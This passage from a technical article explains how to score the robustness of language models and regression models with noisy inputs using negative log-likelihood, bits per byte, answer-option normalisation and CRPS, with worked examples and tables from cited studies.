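answer score: −ln p(y | x̃).

Suppose the prompt is a film review containing the word "dreadful", and the correct answer is "negative". A typo turns it into "dreadfil". If the model gives the correct spelling a probability of 0.01 and the misspelling a probability of 0.000001, the total loss on the text rises by 9.2 nats. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.93, the loss on the answer rises by only 0.02 nats.

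The rise of 9.2 nats reflects how rare misspellings are, not a fault in the model. To give "dreadfil" more probability, the model would have to give less to words that people write more often. The answer score measures how much the typo harmed the prediction the user wants.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inserted filler phrases such as "um" into school maths problems. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell only from 84.5% to 84.0%, while swapping two letters in 10% of the words cut it to 56.9%. Negative log-likelihood computed over the perturbed text would penalise the model for every unexpected "um", although the fillers barely affected its accuracy.

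The negative log-likelihood of the noisy text is the right score when the goal is to predict that text, for example when compressing chat messages. For a model that only continues text, the tester can corrupt the first half of a passage and score the unchanged second half, so that the clean and corrupted versions have the same target.

### Tokens, perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers usually divide a text's total loss by its number of tokens and report either this average or its exponential, called perplexity. Typos change the number of tokens, because a tokenizer stores common words whole and breaks unfamiliar strings into pieces. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the maths problems averaged 59 tokens when clean and 62 with a mistyped letter in 10% of the words.

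Suppose a clean prompt of 59 tokens has a loss of 3.00 nats per token, or 177 nats in total. If typos raise the total by 10% and the token count to 62, the loss per token rises by less than 5%, to 3.14 nats. If the total instead rose by only 4%, the loss per token would fall, and the altered text would look easier to predict than the original.

Dividing by bytes avoids this. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

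bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (NLL per token in nats) / ln 2.

Replacing one letter with another leaves the length unchanged, so the score of a 236-byte prompt rises by the full 10%, from 1.08 to 1.19 bits per byte. But removing accents shortens a French text, because "é" takes two bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding and "e" takes one. When an edit changes the length, the tester should divide the losses on both the clean and perturbed texts by the byte count of the clean text.

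The distortion of the per-token average differs between tokenizers. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". The tokenizer of the model mBERT encodes the correct spelling as one token and the typo as two, while that of the model Comma uses two tokens for both.

Bits per byte makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare, but it still favours some tokenizers. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the best score. The scores for two released tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. These differences came from the tokenizers, which had learned to store common strings as single tokens.

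A tokenizer's head start matters when measuring how much a network learned, but someone choosing a complete system to predict noisy text can ignore it, because the head start is a real advantage in use. Two systems that give every text the same probability also get the same bits per byte, though their NLL per token can differ.

A misspelling changes both the letters of a word and how it is split into tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolate the effect of the split by leaving a prompt's bytes unchanged but dividing them into different tokens, for example "probable" into "prob" and "able". They used the method to study problem solving. A tester could also use it to estimate how much of the rise in an answer's NLL under typos comes from unfamiliar splits alone.

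### Six kinds of noise in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used a text score. They took 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and altered them in six ways:

- **Characters:** random characters replace the originals.
- **Typos:** neighbouring keys replace the originals.
- **Tokens:** random tokens from the model's vocabulary replace the originals.
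- **Words:** random words replace the originals.
- **Synonyms:** words of similar meaning replace the originals.
- **Shuffling:** the tokens in one stretch of the passage change order.

The NLLs per token for the smallest GPT-2 model were:

| Rate | Characters | Typos | Tokens | Words | Synonyms | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.917 | 3.917 | 3.917 | 3.917 | 3.917 | 3.917 |
| 5% | 6.096 | 5.908 | 4.806 | 4.674 | 4.212 | 4.372 |
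| 30% | 7.213 | 7.194 | 8.569 | 7.376 | 5.427 | 6.016 |
| 50% | 6.732 | 6.963 | 10.238 | 8.561 | 6.069 | 6.929 |

Synonyms raise the NLL least at every rate. Random tokens raise it most at the two higher rates, but no model could avoid much of that rise. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a random token costs ln 50,257, or 10.82 nats, even for a forecaster who knows that it is random. If 30% of the tokens are random and the rest cost as much as in clean text, the average is

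0.3 × 10.82 + 0.7 × 3.917 = 5.99.

About 2.07 nats of the 4.65-nat increase in the score therefore come from including unpredictable tokens in the scored text. The remaining 2.58 nats include the effect of the model predicting the other tokens less well.

The NLLs per token for character noise and typos fall as the noise rate rises from 30% to 50%, even though the text gets worse. This is probably because heavy noise breaks words into single characters, which are easier to guess than whole words. A uniform guess among about 80 possible characters has an NLL of only 4.4 nats. The text also splits into more tokens as noise increases. If the token count grew by more than 7% between the two rates, the total NLL under character noise still rose, which can be checked by computing bits per byte.

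Chan and colleagues also compared six models under token substitution. In addition to random replacements, they tried HotFlip, an attack that searches for replacement tokens that raise the NLL of the passage:

| Model | Random, 5% | Random, 30% | HotFlip, 5% | HotFlip, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 8.52 | 5.38 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 8.41 | 5.07 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 8.35 | 5.03 | 10.68 |
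| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 8.29 | 4.89 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 8.87 | 4.81 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 8.61 | 4.48 | 9.80 |

Under random substitution, larger models score better within each family, but GPT-2 XL's advantage over the smallest GPT-2 shrinks from 0.52 nats at 5% substitution to 0.23 at 30%. Larger models are no better at predicting random tokens, and their predictions probably worsen more when noise corrupts the context they rely on.

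HotFlip raises the smallest GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 11.03 nats per token, which is worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary. But the score includes the inserted tokens, so the attack can raise it just by choosing tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The result therefore does not show how much the attack harmed predictions of the remaining original tokens.

Comparisons between the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families are less reliable. At a token substitution rate of 30%, the average NLL of the Qwen2.5 models rose by 0.860 nats more than that of the GPT-2 models. Part of this difference comes from Qwen2.5's larger vocabulary. With about 152,000 tokens, a random token has an NLL of 11.93 nats, compared with 10.82 for GPT-2, which adds 0.33 nats to the average at this rate. Under shuffling, which inserts no new tokens, the average NLL of the GPT-2 models rose by 0.299 nats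 more than that of the Qwen2.5 models. Chan and colleagues warn that subtracting the clean score does not make per-token NLLs comparable across tokenizers.

### Scoring answer options

To compute an answer score for a multiple-choice question, the tester turns the model's token probabilities into probabilities for the options:

1. Append each option to the prompt in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens.
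2. Divide each sum by the option's length, if using length normalisation.
3. Apply the softmax function to the results and compute the NLL of the correct option.

Suppose the question is where the Louvre is, and the options are "Paris" (one token) and "New York City" (three tokens). The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20 and "New York City" 0.05. The other 0.75 goes to replies that match neither option, such as "The museum is in France". The choice of normalisation then decides which answer the model appears to prefer:

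| Score used | Paris | New York City | Probability of Paris | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1.609 | −2.996 | 0.800 | 0.223 |
| Average per token | −1.609 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 1.045 |
| Average per character | −0.322 | −0.230 | 0.477 | 0.740 |

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, note that only the unnormalised scores give the model's true probabilities. Testers normalise because every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. This bias can be large, as Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models show. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, one of these models had an average negative log-likelihood of 40 bits when choosing the correct answer's text from the listed options, compared with 2 bits for a uniform guess over four options. The model gave much higher probability to whichever option had the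 fewest tokens, which caused the poor score.

Length normalisation also changes the model's confidence. If every option has m tokens, dividing by m is equivalent to using a temperature of m. Dividing by the number of characters flattens the probabilities much more. Correct MMLU answers average 44 bytes, so this acts roughly like a temperature of 44 and makes the options look almost equally likely. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that character normalisation often ranks options better than token normalisation on two common benchmarks, so it can improve accuracy. However, an NLL computed from normalised scores is hard to interpret until the tester has fitted a temperature.

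An option's wording also affects its score. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that scoring an option's text confuses how likely it is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to subtract the option's log-probability without the question. Another is to list the options in the prompt and score only their letters. Single-token answers need no length normalisation, as *OLMES* (2024) notes, but the model must be able to answer in that format. In one of Schaeffer and Koyejo's comparisons, all 49 trained models scored at chance when they had to answer with a letter.

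Summed scores also let the tester separate two kinds of failure. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct answer into one part for replying with any of the listed options and another for choosing the right one. For "Paris", the total of 1.609 nats is the sum of −ln 0.25 = 1.386 for the first part and −ln 0.8 = 0.223 for the second. The softmax keeps only the second part. Typos might make a model less likely to reply with any of the listed options but leave its top choice among them unchanged, and reporting both parts would reveal this.

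### French typos in six models

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of 4,200 French questions, each with an original version and two altered ones. The questions cover seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and guessing the star rating of a product review. Each question has only one kind of edit, which is either missing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), missing accents ("ecole" for "école") or keyboard typos. The low-intensity version has edits in 2.5% of words for apostrophes and 5% for the other two kinds. The high-intensity version keeps those edits and doubles the rates.

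The edits never change the correct answer, the order of the options, or any numbers. Two language models screened all the questions for changes in meaning. Three people with good French then reviewed a random 5% of the questions, along with those that one of the models had marked as failing or had not validly assessed. The researchers replaced four questions.

The score is the NLL of a fixed answer code such as "A)" after the altered question. Yu and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the code's tokens and applied softmax over the options. They fitted one temperature per model on 840 original questions and tested on the other 3,360. They also tried correcting the text with LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, before the model read it. The last two columns show the high intensity after temperature scaling alone and after correction and scaling together:

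| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, high | NLL, original | NLL, low | NLL, high | Scaled | Corrected and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96% | 72.17% | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39% | 77.08% | 0.571 | 0.579 | 0.589 | 0.576 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65% | 79.97% | 0.506 | 0.520 | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.503 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41% | 61.07% | 1.123 | 1.127 | 1.130 | 0.927 | 0.920 |
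| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86% | 74.70% | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.806 | 0.645 | 0.634 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66% | 78.04% | 0.873 | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.605 | 0.592 |

NLL rises slightly with perturbation intensity for every model. Paired bootstrap tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, confirm the rise at high intensity only for the three Qwen models. ECE shows no steady trend. For Qwen3-14B, ECE falls from 6.49% to 5.82% and then rises to 6.02%, while NLL rises at both steps.

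Keyboard typos raise negative log-likelihood the most. For Qwen3-8B at high intensity, the average rise over the seven tasks is 0.055 nats for typos, 0.014 for missing apostrophes and 0.012 for missing accents. Typos and missing accents affect the same share of words, so a wrong letter seems to raise this model's negative log-likelihood over four times as much as a missing accent.

On the original questions, Gemma-3-27B is more accurate than Gemma-3-12B but has a worse NLL. The whole difference in NLL comes from the review ratings. Gemma-3-27B predicts about half of them correctly, yet its NLL on them is between 2.15 and 2.48 for every kind and intensity of edit, far above the 1.61 of a uniform guess over five ratings. Without the reviews, the NLL is about 0.63 for the larger model and 0.64 for the smaller. Temperature scaling removes much of the overconfidence and reverses the order on the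 altered questions. At high intensity, the larger model then has an NLL of 0.605 and the smaller 0.645.

**Gemma-3-4B** has the smallest rise in NLL, 0.0065 nats, and the worst NLL at every intensity. A uniform guess would average 1.179 over the seven tasks, so the model had little predictive skill to lose. Despite the small rise in NLL, it changed 11.5% of its answers at high intensity, more than any other model. Of all its answers, 5.3% went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. The share of answers that were wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8 fell from 24.6% to 23.3%, which probably offset some of the added loss.

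Temperature scaling, with temperatures fitted on the original questions, lowers the NLL in all 12 combinations of model and intensity. Correcting the text first lowers it further in all 12, although for Gemma-3-4B the extra gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Which remedy helps more depends on the model. At high intensity, scaling alone lowers Gemma-3-27B's NLL by 0.292 nats and correction alone by 0.018, because most of the model's excess loss was already present on clean text. For Qwen3-8B, scaling lowers the NLL by only 0.006 and correction by 0.015, which is more than half of the increase caused by the edits. A single temperature raises the NLL on some tasks, and Yu and colleagues found that using a separate temperature for each task reversed most of these increases.

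The raw NLLs also depend on how Yu and colleagues scored the answer codes. If a tokenizer splits "A)" into a letter and a nearly certain bracket, averaging the two tokens' log-probabilities halves the letter's, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. Qwen3-32B's fitted temperature of 0.82 would then correspond to about 1.64 on the letter alone, which means overconfidence, whereas 0.82 suggests underconfidence. The scaled scores avoid this problem because the fitted temperature compensates for the averaging.

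Yu and colleagues made mild edits. They left short words, first letters and numbers intact, and avoided typos that produce another common word. These rules help keep the answers valid, but they exclude some of the most harmful typos that people make. When Zhu and colleagues also mistyped 10% of words, in English, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell from 87.8% to 80.3%, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

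### Models that hide their probabilities

Some providers return only the most probable tokens at each step. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, read the probabilities of answer letters from a list of the top 20 tokens. The list contained every answer letter for all of Qwen3.5-4B's queries but only 90% of Gemma4-8B's. Delaunay gave any missing letter a log-probability of −30. This has little effect on accuracy or the Brier score, but in a test of 300 questions, one missing correct letter would add about 0.1 nats to the mean NLL. A missing letter can't be more probable than the last token on the list, so the tester can report a lower bound on the loss.

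If the provider returns no probabilities, the tester can prompt the model to generate them as text. Models tend to generate round numbers, and 0% for the correct answer makes the NLL infinite. Even 1% is imprecise, since it could be rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, a range of 1.1 nats in NLL. In one of Delaunay's tests, the generated probabilities took so few different values that temperature scaling raised the ECE from 9.3% to 14.4%.

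Sampling many answers to the same question and counting them has a similar problem. If the correct option has a probability of 0.02, it has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 samples, which would give an infinite loss. With four options, adding one imaginary answer to each option's count limits the loss to ln 54, or 3.99 nats. But the same limit applies when the true probability is one in a million and the loss should be 13.8 nats. Sampling therefore hides the near-certain errors that NLL is good at exposing. Losses are comparable between models only if the tester uses the same number of samples and the same smoothing for each.

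Samples do give an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. For one question, on the 0-to-2 scale, it is

1 + (share of pairs of answers that agree) − 2 × (share of answers that are correct).

The formula works because two independent answers agree with probability Σₖ pₖ². Two samples per question are enough, although more samples give a steadier estimate.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering usually need to be sampled repeatedly, even if the provider reveals token probabilities. The probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning the model has just written, and another attempt might produce different reasoning and a different letter.

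Decision models such as Jev return a probability for each option directly, which is enough to compute NLL. Delaunay tested seven open models of this kind and found that their separate "confidence" field is not the probability that the answer is right. For option probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, one version of the software running the models would report a confidence of 0.632, and a later version would report 0.844. Asking several questions in one request can also change the answers, so the tester should send each question separately.

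Many studies of commercial models avoid the problem by reporting only accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 for answer letters on six benchmarks. The most harmful word-level edit lowered accuracy by 6.49% on average for Claude and 9.32% for GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues found that keyboard typos cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. These results show that typos still cause errors in strong models, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the models became less confident when they made those errors.

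## Scoring predictions of continuous quantities

When the outcome is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, a model predicts a probability density instead of a list of probabilities. The area under the density over an interval is the probability that the outcome falls in that interval. NLL is minus the logarithm of the density at the observed value, averaged over the test cases. Many regression networks output the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian, and the score for one case is then

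NLL = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term grows with the predicted standard deviation σ, and the second grows with the square of the error measured in units of σ. If the predicted Gaussian is the true distribution, the expected score is 1.419 + ln σ.

### Negative scores and units

A density can exceed 1, so NLL can be negative. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of 3.99 at its centre, which gives a score of −1.384. The score depends on the unit of measurement, so a negative score is not a sign of a good model.

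A model that predicts people's heights with a correct standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an expected NLL of −0.884. In centimetres, the same forecast covers a numerical range 100 times as wide, so its density is 100 times lower everywhere and its NLL rises by ln 100, or 4.605 nats, to 3.721. Dividing the outcomes by their standard deviation s, as many researchers do before training, lowers the NLL by ln s. These shifts are the same for every model, so they don't change the differences between models scored on the same scale. Scores on different scales, or for different quantities, are not comparable.

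Percentage changes in NLL are meaningless for the same reason. *DnNP* (2026), a paper about predictions from noisy inputs, reports that a new method cut NLL by 73% on air-pollution data, from 1.098 to 0.296. The method predicted the logarithm of the pollution level. If that was the natural logarithm, switching to base 10 would subtract 0.834 from both scores, and the reduction would become 304%, although the difference would still be 0.802 nats.

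The reference value for a continuous outcome is the score of a forecast that ignores the input. A Gaussian with the outcomes' mean and standard deviation s scores 1.419 + ln s, where s is in the same unit as the outcomes.

Density scores also have no lower limit. If a thermometer records only tenths of a degree, a model can put ever narrower spikes on the possible readings and push its NLL towards minus infinity without predicting the weather any better. The tester can prevent this by using the negative log of the probability of the whole rounding interval, F(y + δ/2) − F(y − δ/2), where F is the predicted cumulative distribution and δ is the rounding step. This score is never negative and does not depend on the unit of measurement.

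### The cost of a wrong standard deviation

If the mean of a Gaussian prediction is off by 3, the negative log-likelihood is 5.42 nats when the predicted standard deviation is 1 and 2.52 nats when it is 3. For a single known error, the negative log-likelihood is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the error.

A model has to state its uncertainty before it sees the error, so the expected cost matters more. If the mean is right, the true variance is v and the model states s², the expected NLL exceeds the best possible value by

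½ [v/s² − 1 − ln(v/s²)].

Stating a third of the true standard deviation adds 2.901 nats to the score, while stating three times the true value adds only 0.654. Stating a tenth adds 47.2 nats, and stating ten times adds 1.8. Noise in the inputs makes errors larger, so a model that keeps the standard deviation it states for clean inputs understates the spread of its errors and receives the larger penalty.

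### What noisy inputs do to a regression

Suppose a quantity follows a line of slope 2, with random variation of variance 1 around it. A sensor measures the input with a random error of standard deviation 0.5, and the prior is flat, meaning all true inputs were equally plausible before the reading.

An input error of u moves the prediction by 2u, so the input noise adds 2² × 0.5² = 1 to the error variance, which doubles from 1 to 2. The expected scores are:

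| | Error variance | Stated variance | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1 | 1 | 1.419 |
| Noisy input, model unaware | 2 | 1 | 1.919 |
| Noisy input, model aware | 2 | 2 | 1.766 |

Lost information accounts for 0.347 nats of the 0.500-nat rise, and misplaced confidence accounts for the other 0.153. *DnNP* proves that a model that treats noisy inputs as clean and keeps its output variance fixed always incurs a penalty of at least the second amount, which is given by the formula in the previous section. In this example the bound is exact because every distribution is Gaussian.

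A flat prior is a simplification. If the true inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a reading of 1 is more likely to come from a true input below 1 than above it. The best estimate of the true input is 0.8 times the reading, with a variance of 0.2. The best prediction then has a slope of 1.6 and a variance of 1.8, and scores 1.713. Raising the variance without changing the slope gives 1.766.

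Unlike random error, a constant sensor error can be subtracted from the readings. If the sensor always reads 0.5 too high, every prediction is off by 1 and the unaware model again scores 1.919, but subtracting 0.5 from each reading restores the clean score. *Input Bias Correction in Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) uses the estimated bias to correct the mean and the remaining random error to widen the variance.

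### The first-order formula and its limits

For a curved function f, the usual approximation replaces the curve with its tangent at the best estimate of the true input:

output variance ≈ σ² + gᵀΣg.

Here σ² is the variance around the curve, g is the vector of f's slopes in each input direction, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the remaining uncertainty about the true input. With one input, the added term is the squared slope times the input variance.

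Input noise therefore matters most where the function is steep, as *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval* (2020) points out. When the slope varies, widening the variance equally for all inputs scores worse than matching it to the slope at each input. Suppose half of the test inputs lie where the function is flat and half where its slope is 4, with the same sensor noise as before. The correct variances are 1 for the flat half and 5 for the steep half. Stating these gives an average NLL of 1.821, while stating 3 everywhere gives 1.968.

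The approximation fails when the slope changes noticeably over the range of the input error. At the bottom of the curve f(x) = 2x², the slope is zero, so the formula adds no variance. But an input uncertainty of standard deviation 0.5 raises the outcome's mean by 0.5 and its variance from 1 to 1.5. A model that uses the formula scores 1.794, compared with 1.622 for a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance. The true distribution is also skewed, so a forecast with the right shape would score slightly better than that Gaussian.

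Errors in the training inputs are harder to treat as extra output noise. *Gaussian Process Prediction under Gaussian Input Error* (Rahman and Taskin, 2026) studies predictions from measurements taken at slightly wrong locations. Such errors also change how strongly the measurements correlate with one another and with the target, so a model that only adds output noise can be misspecified.

Rahman and Taskin also prove that small location errors can reduce the expected squared error of a predictor that accounts for them. For one common model of rough functions in one dimension, this happens at every target away from the training points. The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the instrument measures the function at the displaced location, rather than degrading a measurement taken at the intended one. Someone who also knew the true locations could predict at least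 as accurately.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The main alternative to NLL for continuous outcomes is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It compares the predicted cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt.

For each threshold t, the integrand is the squared error of the predicted probability that the outcome is at most t, which is a two-class Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. The CRPS integrates these scores over all thresholds. Lower is better, and the CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. For a forecast of a single value with no uncertainty, it equals the absolute error (*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, 2025). Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) list both NLL and CRPS as strictly proper in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using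 Proper Scoring Rules*. Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's mean.

Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, give the formula for a Gaussian forecast:

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard Gaussian. For large errors, this is almost exactly the absolute error minus 0.564σ. Its tail is linear, while the tail of the Gaussian NLL is quadratic. Brunzema and colleagues use CRPS to train models of moving systems, partly because one large error can dominate a training step under NLL.

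The two scores treat a wrong standard deviation very differently. With a true standard deviation of 1, the expected scores rise by:

| Stated standard deviation | Added NLL | Added CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.197 | 0.181 |
| 0.333 | 2.901 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.266 |
| 10 | 1.808 | 1.813 |

Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe CRPS as penalising overconfidence and underconfidence similarly, and NLL as penalising overconfidence severely. In fact, CRPS penalises a forecast more for being too wide than for being too narrow by the same factor.

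In the example with slope 2, expected CRPS rises from 0.564 on clean inputs to 0.818 on noisy ones for the unaware model, and to 0.798 for the aware model. Misplaced confidence accounts for 8% of the unaware model's rise in CRPS, compared with 31% of its rise in NLL. NLL therefore shows much more clearly whether a model widens its predictions when its inputs get worse.

Changing the unit multiplies every CRPS by the same number, so it doesn't change rankings. But within one test set, CRPS gives more weight to cases with a larger spread. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) illustrates this with two observations whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. The same relative error adds ten times as much to the CRPS of the second observation as to that of the first, but adds the same amount to the NLL of both.

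NLL and CRPS can rank two models differently on a test that mixes clean and noisy inputs. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.1 for the clean half and 1 for the noisy half. Model K states the true standard deviation on the clean half but twice the true value on the noisy half. Model L states the true standard deviation on the noisy half but five times the true value on the clean half. These errors add 0.159 nats to K's average NLL and 0.565 to L's, so K has the better average NLL. They add 0.046 to K's average CRPS and 0.034 to L's, so L has the better average CRPS.

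Neither weighting is always right. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts, where weighting counties equally would give people in small counties too much influence. They propose a scaled CRPS for users who want relative errors to count equally. Reporting CRPS separately for each severity in a perturbed test avoids most of the problem.

### Outliers and heavier-tailed predictions

The quadratic penalty comes from the Gaussian and not from NLL itself. A model can predict a distribution with heavier tails, which gives more probability to extreme outcomes. Two common choices are the Laplace distribution and Student's t-distribution. Here are the scores for errors of different sizes, with all the predicted distributions scaled to a standard deviation of 1:

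| Error | Gaussian NLL | Laplace NLL | Student-t NLL (3 degrees of freedom) | Gaussian CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.919 | 0.347 | 0.452 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 1.419 | 1.761 | 1.838 | 0.602 |
| 3 | 5.419 | 4.589 | 5.057 | 2.437 |
| 10 | 50.919 | 14.489 | 9.682 | 9.436 |
| 30 | 450.919 | 42.773 | 14.059 | 29.436 |

The Laplace penalty grows linearly with the error, and the Student-t penalty grows only logarithmically. If one case in 1,000 has an error of 30, perhaps because a sensor glitched, it adds 0.451 nats to the Gaussian model's average score but only 0.014 to the Student-t model's.

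If the outcomes really are Gaussian, predicting a Laplace distribution with the right standard deviation raises the expected NLL by only 0.056 nats. *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) recommends training with a heavier-tailed distribution because a Gaussian is not robust to outliers in the training data. The argument for the Gaussian is that a model with the true mean and variance gets the lowest expected Gaussian NLL, even when the data are not Gaussian (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, *Mask2Cause*, 2026).

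If a model outputs only a mean and a variance, the tester has to choose the shape of the distribution, and that choice can determine the result when errors are extreme. A test report should name the distribution used. Switching to CRPS also reduces the influence of outliers, but the penalty still grows linearly with the size of the error.

### Forecasts that exist only as samples

Some models produce samples instead of a density. For example, a weather service may run a simulation 50 times from slightly different starting conditions and publish the 50 results. Bosse and colleagues explain that computing NLL then requires estimating a density from the samples, while CRPS can use the samples directly.

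The usual density estimate puts a small Gaussian, called a kernel, on each sample and averages them. Far from the samples, the kernel width determines the score. If the largest of 50 samples is 2.2 and the outcome is 4, the same forecast has an NLL of about 21.6 nats with a kernel width of 0.3 and at most 8.8 nats with a width of 0.6. A fair comparison by NLL therefore needs the same number of samples and the same smoothing for every model, as it does with sampled answers from language models.

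CRPS avoids this choice because it also equals

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, and the second subtracts half the average distance between samples. For samples of 1, 2 and 4 and an outcome of 3, the terms are 1.333 and 1, so the estimate is 0.333.

The second average should cover only pairs of different samples. Including each sample's zero distance from itself would give 0.667 in this example. For a perfect forecaster with m samples, including these zeros multiplies the expected score by (m + 1)/m, a 10% increase with ten samples, which would favour models that supply more samples.

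When a model predicts several quantities at once, researchers usually average the CRPS over them. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) notes that this average tests each quantity's distribution separately but not how the quantities vary together. The NLL of a joint density tests both.

### Neural processes with noisy inputs

*DnNP*, from November 2026, tests neural processes, networks that take a few measured points of an unknown function and predict a distribution for its value at other points. An ordinary neural process treats its inputs as exact, but the paper's denoising version first estimates the clean inputs and their uncertainty.

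The main synthetic test used random smooth functions of one input. The researchers added noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to the locations of the measured points and trained separate models at each level. The denoising model had the lower NLL at all five. Its NLL also changed little when the noise estimate was wrong. With true noise of 0.3 and estimates from half to twice that value, it stayed between about 0.47 and 0.54.

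The tests on real sensors show how to read NLL alongside the root mean squared error (RMSE). A Gaussian forecast with a given RMSE and the best single standard deviation scores 1.419 + ln RMSE. Comparing a model's NLL with this figure shows roughly whether its stated uncertainty fits its errors:

| Data and inputs besides location | Model | RMSE | NLL | 1.419 + ln RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, humidity | Ordinary | 0.457 | 1.098 | 0.636 |
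| | Denoising | 0.320 | 0.296 | 0.280 |
| Air pressure, temperature | Ordinary | 0.052 | −1.240 | −1.538 |
| | Denoising | 0.036 | −1.239 | −1.905 |

On the pollution data, from 34 sensors in a Massachusetts town, NLL improved by 0.80 nats. Smaller errors account for about 0.36 nats of this and better-fitting uncertainty estimates for about 0.45. The ordinary model's RMSE was 41% lower than that of a constant forecast, but its NLL was only slightly better than the constant forecast's 1.165.

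On the pressure data, the denoising model's RMSE was 31% lower than the ordinary model's, but its NLL was no better. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) shows that RMSE and NLL can disagree like this even in linear regression. Here the cause may be a minimum standard deviation in the software. The ordinary model's NLLs on all three sets of pressure inputs are within 0.01 nats of what a constant standard deviation of 0.1 would give. A standard deviation of 0.1 is about twice the model's typical error in the table, so reducing errors further would improve the NLL only slightly. The denoising model's lower RMSE makes it the better choice for point estimates, but anyone who needs the uncertainty should first find out why it is so wide.

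A third test shows that NLL can be the wrong measure even when it works as intended. The models filled in handwritten digits from 100 pixels whose recorded positions were noisy. As the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.5, on a scale where the image is 2 units wide, the share of the denoising model's digits recognisable as the right number fell from 66% to 12%, but its NLL improved slightly, from −0.0616 to −0.0628. The NLL was averaged over 784 pixels, each scored separately, so it measured typical brightness errors and not whether the pixels formed the right digit. For a user who wants to read the digit, the NLL of the digit's label would be a better score.

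### Fifty training runs

In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked how far a score from one training run can be trusted. They trained four types of model on six regression datasets, using 50 random training sets at each of nine sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples.

A single run was sometimes a poor guide to average performance. On data about bicycle hire in Seoul, with 100 training examples, a network that predicted its own variance had only a 5.9% chance of a CRPS within 10% of its 50-run average. More training data did not always improve the score. On a robot-arm dataset, the same type of network had an average CRPS of 0.62 with 100 examples, 0.83 with 500 and 0.27 with 1,000.

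The researchers then checked whether the variance of a score across runs indicates the relative error of a single run. They measured this with a rank correlation on each of the five datasets other than their own synthetic one:

| Score | Rank correlation | Datasets where error rose steadily with variance |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.966 to 0.998 | 5 of 5 |
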